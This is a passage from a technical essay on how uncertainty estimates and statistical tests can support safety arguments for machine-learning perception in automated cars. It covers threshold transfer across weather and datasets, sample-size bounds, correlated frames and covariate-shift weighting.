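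A metric also has to help show that the vehicle will meet its acceptance criteria. According to a question-and-answer article from UL, a safety-testing company, this is the first priority for any machine-learning metric, and metrics that don't help are of no use for a SOTIF analysis. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (2024) finds that it is often unclear how metrics relate to safety requirements and how to choose their target values. An average vacuity of 0.05 over a test drive has this problem, because it doesn't give a rate of collisions or missed obstacles.

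The estimate can still help to organise direct evidence. Suppose 99% of test scenes have low uncertainty, and the network fails on 1 in 100,000 of those scenes and 1 in 100 of the others. The overall failure rate is then about 1 in 9,000. If the share of high-uncertainty scenes rises to 5% in winter, the manufacturer can predict a rate of about 1 in 2,000 before it has collected many winter failures. The evidence comes from counted failures, and the uncertainty estimate only divides the scenes into groups. The prediction assumes that the failure rate within each group stays the same in winter, which the manufacturer would have to test separately.

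### What is missing from the vocabulary

Gansch and Adee's category of ontological uncertainty poses a problem for all four roles. They illustrate it with a model of two planets that orbit each other. If astronomers don't know exactly how the mass is distributed inside each planet, their predictions will be slightly off. This uncertainty is epistemic because they know what they are missing and can measure it. If there is also a third planet that nobody has seen, the uncertainty is ontological because the model lacks something that exists. Measuring the first two planets more precisely won't correct the model until somebody notices that their movements contradict it and adds the third.

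An evidential classifier has a fixed vocabulary in the same sense. If its classes are car, pedestrian and background, the probabilities of those three always sum to 1, even at a vacuity of 1, so none is left for another kind of object. High vacuity at the overturned trailer would mean only that the network produced little evidence for its classes. That could be enough to start a handover, and an engineer reviewing the recording later could add the missing class. But the network might equally produce strong evidence for background, and vacuity would then be low.

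Adding a class called "other" helps only partly, because somebody has to choose its training examples. Borg and colleagues report a related problem in SMIRK, where using synthetic training data from a simulator particularly limits the validity of negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects its developers modelled, so its images are a poor sample of the non-pedestrian objects on real roads.

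The specification's vocabulary can also be incomplete. Rueß and Burton call a difference between the intended function and the specified one a "semantic gap". A manufacturer might intend its car to stop for anything solid in the lane, but write a requirement to detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A network could meet that requirement perfectly and with low uncertainty, and the car could still drive into a fallen crate.

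Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred, and suggest the degree of surprise at a new observation as a rough way to tell them apart. For ontological uncertainty, they put more trust in observing cars in the field, and they want the safety case to show that the manufacturer has addressed it. This favours using uncertainty estimates to monitor cars in the field, together with signals that don't depend on the network's list of classes, such as lidar points that match no detected object.

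### The network's uncertainty and the assessor's

The network's epistemic uncertainty is about a scene, such as whether the grey shape ahead is a vehicle, while an assessor reading the safety case is uncertain about the argument: whether the test roads resemble the real ones, whether the labels are correct, and whether meeting the validation target implies that the car meets the acceptance criterion. Burton and Herd addressed uncertainty in safety arguments for machine learning in 2023. Rueß and Burton had earlier suggested a principle for it, that a system should be "as certain/confident as reasonably possible", by analogy with the established rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

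The network's uncertainty about a scene and the assessor's uncertainty about the network can move in opposite directions. A newly trained network may have very low uncertainty on nearly every scene while the assessor, who has seen hardly any test results, is very unsure how safe it is. In dense fog the network's uncertainty may be high, but the assessor may have few doubts if the manufacturer has shown in many trials that the car slows down and stops safely there. More test data reduces the assessor's uncertainty without changing the network. Retraining the network on more data may reduce its uncertainty but raise the assessor's, because the result is a new network that needs testing again.

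The two are easy to confuse because the same mathematics can describe both. Dempster-Shafer theory, on which subjective logic builds, assigns "mass" to sets of possible answers as well as to single ones. Mass on a set represents evidence that doesn't distinguish between its members. The belief in an answer is the mass assigned to that answer alone, and its plausibility is all the mass that doesn't contradict it. The true probability should lie between belief and plausibility. In an evidential classifier, the gap between them is the same for every class and equals the vacuity. For the odd shape with evidence of 2 for car and none for the other two classes, the belief in "car" is 0.4 and the plausibility is 1.

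Patel and Jung apply this theory to the safety analysis of their cyclist scenario. They consider four outcomes (the lidar system detects the cyclist, detects the lorry, misses an object or reports one that isn't there) and eleven sources of uncertainty, including rain, fog and the quality of the network's training. They derive masses from simulation data and combine them with Yager's rule, which treats conflict between sources as ignorance. Suppose one source gives a mass of 0.6 to "detects the cyclist", another gives 0.5 to "misses an object", and each leaves the rest undecided:

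| | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the cyclist | 0.43 | 0.3 |
| Misses an object | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| Undecided | 0.29 | 0.5 |

The conflict between the two sources has a mass of 0.3. Dempster's rule discards this mass and scales up the remaining masses, whereas Yager's rule adds it to the undecided share. Yager's rule is more cautious for a safety analysis, since conflict between sources is a reason for doubt.

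The results are less settled than the method. Patel and Jung rank each source by the gap between belief and plausibility. On this measure, rain, lidar performance and road surface have a high impact, and scattering of the laser signal has a low one. But in a second analysis, based on how much belief and plausibility vary, scattering is one of the two most important sources. They set the boundaries between low, moderate and high impact at percentiles of their own results, so some source would count as high even if the actual risk were small. They acknowledge that assigning masses can be subjective, that the conclusions depend on the combination rule, and that the analysis leaves out changes over time.

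An analysis like this could help an assessor see which parts of an argument are poorly supported. But using the network's vacuity in it as a measure of the assessor's doubt would be a mistake. If a network classifies the trailer as road with a vacuity of 0.01, that number would make the argument look stronger where it is wrong.

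## Does a threshold tested in one condition hold in another?

A threshold tested in one condition does not always hold in another, and proving that it does takes far more data than the public driving datasets contain. Learn then Test can give an uncertainty threshold a statistical guarantee, but only for driving that resembles the recordings engineers used to select it. A safety analysis also has to cover rain, long distances and every other triggering condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) selected thresholds for a lidar detector in one condition and used them unchanged in another. Its literature search found no earlier study that had tested this for lidar object detection.

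### The detector and the test

The detector was PointPillars, a network that finds cars in lidar point clouds and draws a box around each one. Patel and Jung trained four copies from different random starting weights on KITTI, a German dataset, and another four on nuScenes. These are deep ensembles, not evidential models. A detection exists only if at least three of the four networks find the car, and two indicators then measure its uncertainty:

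$$u_s = 1 - \text{average overlap between pairs of boxes}, \qquad u_e = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k$$

The overlap is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. Network *k* has confidence $s_k$, which is 0 if it detects nothing. If three networks detect a car with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their boxes overlap by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then the spatial indicator $u_s$ is 0.3 and the existence indicator $u_e$ is 0.4.

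The system rejects every detection whose indicator is above the threshold, so the planner never receives it. The performance target limits wrong detections among the accepted ones. For each frame, Patel and Jung calculated the share of accepted detections that were wrong, for example because the box contained no car, and then averaged these shares over all frames. The test has three steps:

1. Learn then Test selects a threshold on recordings from the first condition, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting one that exceeds the limit.
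2. The engineers apply that threshold to separate recordings from the second condition and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there.
3. If the whole interval is within the limit, the target is "applicable" in the second condition. If the whole interval is above the limit, it is "not applicable". Otherwise the outcome is "not determined".

Patel and Jung took thresholds set in one condition and applied them in another. They did this between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain in nuScenes, and between the two datasets, each with its own detector. Switching datasets changes the sensor, city, traffic and trained network together, so that comparison serves as a control. They set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, plus exploratory limits of 5% and 10%, and recorded these limits and their predictions before computing any outcome.

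### What happened to the thresholds

The table gives the results when each frame counts as one independent piece of evidence. Patel and Jung repeated the test on five random divisions of the same frames.

| Transfer | 1% limit | 10% exploratory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far | Exceeded on one of five divisions (KITTI, spatial indicator) | Exceeded on at least four of five, for at least one indicator |
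| Far to near | Exceeded on three of five (nuScenes, existence indicator) | Met on all five |
| Clear to rain | Never shown to be exceeded | Exceeded on at least four of five, for at least one indicator |
| Rain to clear | Never shown to be exceeded | Met on all five |
| nuScenes to KITTI, spatial indicator | Exceeded on all five | Exceeded on all five |

The thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections. The change of condition only partly explains this, since thresholds selected and used in the same condition kept a median of at most 33%. When Patel and Jung moved the spatial threshold from KITTI to nuScenes, it kept almost no detections but still met the limit, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. A system that rejected every car would therefore meet any limit, so they report the share of correct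 detections kept (retention) with every "applicable" outcome.

At limits of 0.1% and 0.01%, Learn then Test couldn't select a threshold in any condition, because there were too few frames.

### Why AUROC missed the change in rain

AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks wrong detections above correct ones, fell only when the thresholds moved from near to far cars.

| Transfer and indicator | AUROC | Wrong detections, before any threshold |
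|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI, spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes, spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes, existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI, spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain the detector made more mistakes, but the indicator ranked detections as well as before. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones in both kinds of weather. If 33% of all detections are wrong, about 7.6% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 42% are wrong, that share rises to 10.8%, which exceeds a 10% limit even though the ranking is unchanged.

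The actual average per frame rose further, from 9% to 17%, because wrong detections were also spread differently across the frames. A wrong detection adds 10% to a frame's score if it is one of ten accepted detections, and 100% if it is the only one. The rain results come from only 24 short scenes, which also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so they don't show that rain itself caused the change.

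The scale of the indicator differed between the datasets. The median spatial uncertainty of correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI. A threshold selected on nuScenes at the 10% limit was therefore too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes. The indicator nevertheless separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI.

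The test and its data requirements carry over to evidential models, because Learn then Test works with any score, but the measured error rates and retention do not. The shifting scale could easily be a worse problem for evidential models, since vacuity also depends on the number of classes and the regulariser's weight. For a handover monitor, an engineer would count failures that didn't trigger a handover instead of wrong detections that the threshold accepted.

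### How many recordings a claim needs

There is a simple minimum for the amount of data. Suppose the true failure rate is just above the limit *α*, and each of *n* independent recordings either contains a failure or doesn't. The chance that all *n* are free of failures is then about $(1-\alpha)^n$. To claim that the rate is within the limit, with at most a probability *δ* of being wrong, this chance has to be no larger than *δ*:

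$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The inequality changes direction because $\ln(1-\alpha)$ is negative. Patel and Jung use a *δ* of 0.05 to select a threshold and 0.025 to test it, because the other 0.025 covers the opposite error. This gives the following minimum numbers for each condition.

| Limit | To select a threshold | To test it |
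|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

A limit ten times as strict needs about ten times as many recordings, while halving *δ* adds only 69 at the 1% limit. These counts are best cases because they assume that no recording contains a failure. With an exact binomial test, selecting a threshold at the 1% limit takes 473 recordings if one contains a failure and 628 if two do.

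The minimum applies to any test that requires no assumption about how failures are distributed and in which fewer failures never weaken the evidence. A better uncertainty estimate can make failure-free recordings more likely, but it can't reduce the number of recordings required. The minimum applies only to showing that a threshold meets a limit, but a few recordings full of failures can be enough to show that it doesn't.

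### Neighbouring frames are not separate evidence

The 6,019 frames in the nuScenes validation set would be plenty for a 1% limit if they were independent, but they come from only 150 scenes, each about 20 seconds long with roughly 40 frames. Consecutive frames are half a second apart and show the same objects from almost the same position. If the detector mistakes a parked caravan for a car, it may repeat the mistake in all 40 frames of the scene. Likewise, 40 frames without a mistake are evidence from only one stretch of road.

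A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the loss. If *N* frames come from scenes of *m* frames each, and the correlation between errors in two frames of the same scene is *ρ*, the effective number of independent frames is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Patel and Jung's test set had 67 scenes, or about 2,680 frames. These would be equivalent to about 211 independent frames if the correlation between frames in the same scene were 0.3, and to 67 if it were 1, both well below the 368 required. They have not yet measured this correlation, so they repeated the analysis with each scene or drive as one unit. Even that may overstate the amount of independent data, because some nuScenes scenes come from the same continuous recording and share the car, the day and the weather.

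With this way of counting, neither dataset could show that a threshold met any of the target limits. Only five of 240 outcomes were definite, compared with 168 when Patel and Jung counted frames. All five were "applicable" at the exploratory 10% limit on nuScenes. Each selection and test part had 9 to 12 rain scenes, too few even for the 10% limit, and KITTI's 45 drives were also too few once split. The data also did not show that any transfer exceeded a limit, so the earlier failures are no longer statistically established.

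These results are still informative. In a further run, Patel and Jung counted frames again but kept all frames of a scene in the same part of the data. The transfers that had failed on at least four of five divisions did so again, so the failures were not caused by neighbouring frames being split between the selection and test data. The failure between datasets is the most convincing because it occurred at every limit tested and the shift in scale helps to explain it.

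A manufacturer that wants to show that a 1% limit holds in rain would need at least 667 independent rain recordings, 299 to select the threshold and 368 to test it. It can record in rain on purpose, because the test needs enough examples of each condition, however often that condition occurs in ordinary driving. The manufacturer then has to combine the result with separate data on how often it rains.

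### The cars that never reach the planner

A limit on wrong detections does not restrict the number of missed cars, and lowering the threshold to meet it makes the system miss more of them. On nuScenes, only 39.8% of the cars marked by annotators had a matching detection before Patel and Jung applied any threshold. If a threshold then keeps 29% of the correct detections, about 12% of the marked cars reach the planner. On KITTI, the same calculation gives about 25%. Both shares are too low for safe driving. A production detector should do much better, since the marked cars include distant and barely visible ones and the nuScenes networks had only about half the usual training.

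Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of marked cars that must reach the planner. Engineers can test it with the same kind of confidence interval in the same conditions. If the second limit is 5% missed cars, they need at least 72 independent recordings, and more if any of them contains a missed car. A threshold strict enough for the first target may fail the second, in which case engineers have to improve the detector.

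An overturned trailer could escape both targets, because the detector might produce no box for it and the study counts only cars.

### A new threshold or a common one

If a threshold fails in a second condition, the most direct fix is to choose a different threshold for that condition. The car must then detect which condition it is in. It can get distance from the position of each bounding box, but for weather it needs a rain signal, and the manufacturer has to account for that signal's errors.

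A common threshold avoids this. It has to pass the selection test in every listed condition, with the permitted error probability divided among them. For ten conditions and a 1% limit, the minimum for selection rises from 299 to 528 recordings per condition. A threshold that meets the limit in both clear weather and rain also meets it for any mix of the two, because an average can't exceed its largest part. However, retention is lower in the easier conditions. In the near and far tests, a common threshold never demonstrably exceeded the limit, but it kept fewer of the correct detections nearby.

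Both repairs assume that the rain on future drives resembles the recorded rain. A threshold selected in drizzle is not guaranteed to hold in a cloudburst, even if both count as "rain".

### Giving some recordings more weight

Engineers can also correct for a known change in the mix of conditions by reweighting old recordings. If *L* is the loss and *x* describes the input, the risk in use is

$$R_{\text{use}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}[w(X)\,L], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{recorded}}(x)}$$

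If rain makes up 5% of the recordings but 20% of future driving, each rain recording gets a weight of 4 and each dry one about 0.84. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used such weights to build prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They tested the method on aircraft-wing noise measurements. After a change in the inputs, the intervals contained 82.2% of the true values without weights and 90.8% with the correct weights.

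The first of the guarantee's three assumptions is that the relationship between input and outcome stays the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 text, gives the example of a population in which some demographic groups become more common but the relationship within each group doesn't change. In driving, the detector would have to fail as often in future rain as in recorded rain.

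The second is that the engineers know the weights or can estimate them accurately, which they can do from unlabelled recordings. The third, set out in *KMM-CP* (2026), is overlap, which means that every kind of input that occurs in use must also be possible in the recordings. Weighting therefore can't adapt a threshold selected only in clear weather to rain, because its formula would divide by zero.

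Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is usually approximated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the rain example, 10,000 independent recordings would be equivalent to about 6,800 equally weighted ones. If only 0.5% of them showed rain, they would be equivalent to about 1,200, because a few heavily weighted recordings would dominate the result.

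Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, calculates this loss of usable data more precisely. In his example, a group makes up 0.05% of the recordings and about 1% of future cases, so its weight is 21. An older method that randomly discards recordings to match the new mix keeps about one in 21. Pournaderi's bound depends mainly on the average weight of the most heavily weighted future cases, whose share of all future cases equals the risk limit. At a 5% limit, the top 5% have an average weight of 5.2, so about four times as much data remains useful as with the older method. At a 1% limit, this advantage would largely disappear because the group alone fills the top 1%. He also describes a weighted version of Learn then Test. His main results assume that the weights and their maximum are known, and the largest weight in a sample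 does not establish that maximum.

### Bounds for data that do not match

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, a 2022 paper, drops the assumption that new data resemble the old and calculates how much of the guarantee could be lost. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the result as

$$P(\text{correct coverage}) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{w}_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i)$$

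Here *Z* is the list of recordings followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ is the same list with the new case and recording *i* swapped. The total-variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The engineer fixes the weights $\tilde{w}_i$ beforehand, ideally making them small for recordings unlike the new case. If swapping does not change the list's distribution, every distance is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds.

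The bound is valid, but it is usually too loose for driving. If rain rises from 5% of recordings to 20% of driving and all recordings have equal weight, the total loss is at least about 15 percentage points, so a 1% limit becomes a guarantee of 16% at best. This is a worst case, and the actual risk might still be below 1%. Using the bound also requires knowing the distance between the recordings and future driving, or an upper limit on it, and there is no basis for either when the hazard is one that no one has seen.

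### Adding up risk by situation

A safety case can also keep conditions separate and add up their risks. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, split the rate of dangerous perception errors this way:

$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_j P(\text{error}\mid \text{condition } j)\,P(\text{condition } j)$$

Their example is a PointPillars detector that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. They calculated that a crash requires the detector to miss the car in at least 14 of up to 55 frames. The detector missed 5.2% of cars ahead in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. Allowing for small samples raises these rates to upper limits of 6.7% and 11%. If misses in different frames are independent, the chance of 14 or more misses is at most 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones.

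Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the total but account for nearly 90% of the calculated risk. The detector missed slightly fewer cars in them, so their higher calculated risk comes from having only 67 test frames. A manufacturer can use this result to see where more testing would lower the bound most.

Salay and colleagues multiply the combined rate by how often the car meets a stopped vehicle, which they cautiously assume happens at every junction. At 40 km/h with a junction every 500 metres, this gives an upper bound of about one crash per 125 hours of driving. The figure comes from a worked example and is not an estimate of the real crash rate.

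The calculation also relies heavily on the assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues warn that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case where it misses a car in every frame or in none, a 6.7% miss rate would produce a dangerous sequence about once in 15 approaches, nearly 6,000 times as often as if misses were independent.

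Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, update such estimates as data arrive from testing or from shadow mode, in which a component runs in the car without affecting it. For each situation they calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

where *r* counts successes and *s* counts failures. The second formula is vacuity for two classes, but with actual counts as evidence, so *u* measures the assessor's uncertainty about the detector and falls as data accumulate.

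The method was tested with an object detector on 10,000 road images. The detector found 65% of the people across all conditions, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. From those 22 cases, the formulas give an estimated detection rate of 0.25 and a *u* of 0.083. If the cases were independent, a detector with a true rate of 65% would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding five or fewer. But some of the people may have been in the same image, which would make this evidence weaker.

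When Herd and colleagues weighted each situation by its frequency, the average stayed at 65%, but its uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled count. The pooled count did not reflect how little data some situations had. But the number of situations grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and testing a 1% limit in all of them would take at least 21.7 million independent recordings.

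### Conditions that nobody has listed

Suppose a share $\pi_0$ of driving falls outside every condition on the manufacturer's list. The total risk is then

$$R = \sum_{\text{listed } c} \pi_c R_c + \pi_0 R_0$$

The repairs above can improve the estimates in the sum, but they provide no data about $R_0$, the failure rate in the unlisted conditions. $R_0$ could be as high as 1, so these conditions could add as much as $\pi_0$ to the total. A common threshold is checked only in the conditions that engineers thought to test, and weighting the recordings can't cover a trailer that appears in none of them. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their combined estimate doesn't account for situations that nobody has encountered or thought of.

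Salay and colleagues include a term for the risk outside their list, but their worked example does not assign it a value. They suggest that it could be estimated from crash statistics, because an existing list of pre-crash scenarios covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles. This assumes that automated cars would crash in the same situations as human drivers. The suggestion is weakest for errors people rarely make, such as mistaking a trailer for the sky.

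A catch-all category such as "ordinary conditions" doesn't solve the problem either. The overturned trailer would belong to it on a clear day, but would change the category's average failure rate too little to notice.

Random samples of ordinary driving contain unlisted conditions in proportion to how often they occur. If none of *n* independent drives contains a failure, the zero-failure bound limits the total failure rate, from all causes, to about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. With 3,000 drives, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A trailer that appears on one drive in 100,000 and always causes a failure would be absent from such a sample about 97% of the time. The bound would still be correct, but it would be a hundred times the failure rate due to the trailer. Recordings made separately for each listed condition can't bound the total failure rate, because they leave out unlisted conditions.

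### What a fleet can add

A fleet can record far more independent drives than a research dataset contains, and it can measure how often each listed condition occurs. It also supplies the unlabelled recordings that engineers need to estimate weights. Patel and Jung propose studying whether uncertainty values from cars in use could reveal changes like those they found, without labels. In the invented rain example with the fixed threshold, the share of rejected detections would rise from about 57% to 61%. Data from a large fleet could reveal this increase, but the increase alone would not show whether the detector was making more mistakes or had become less certain about correct detections.

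The main limitation is still the lack of labels. If the perception system classifies a trailer as road but the car passes it in the next lane, the drive looks successful. Comparing lidar with camera detections, or labelling samples of the recordings, would expose only some of these errors.

Collisions are easier to count. Suppose 1,000 cars drive eight hours a day for a year without a collision caused by perception, and each car's day counts as one independent unit. The zero-failure bound then limits the rate to about one such collision per million hours, including collisions in unlisted conditions. That is ten times the rate allowed by the earlier example criterion, one collision with a stationary obstacle per 10 million hours. The true bound would be weaker because cars with the same network in the same storm are not independent, and retraining the network during the year would weaken it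 further.
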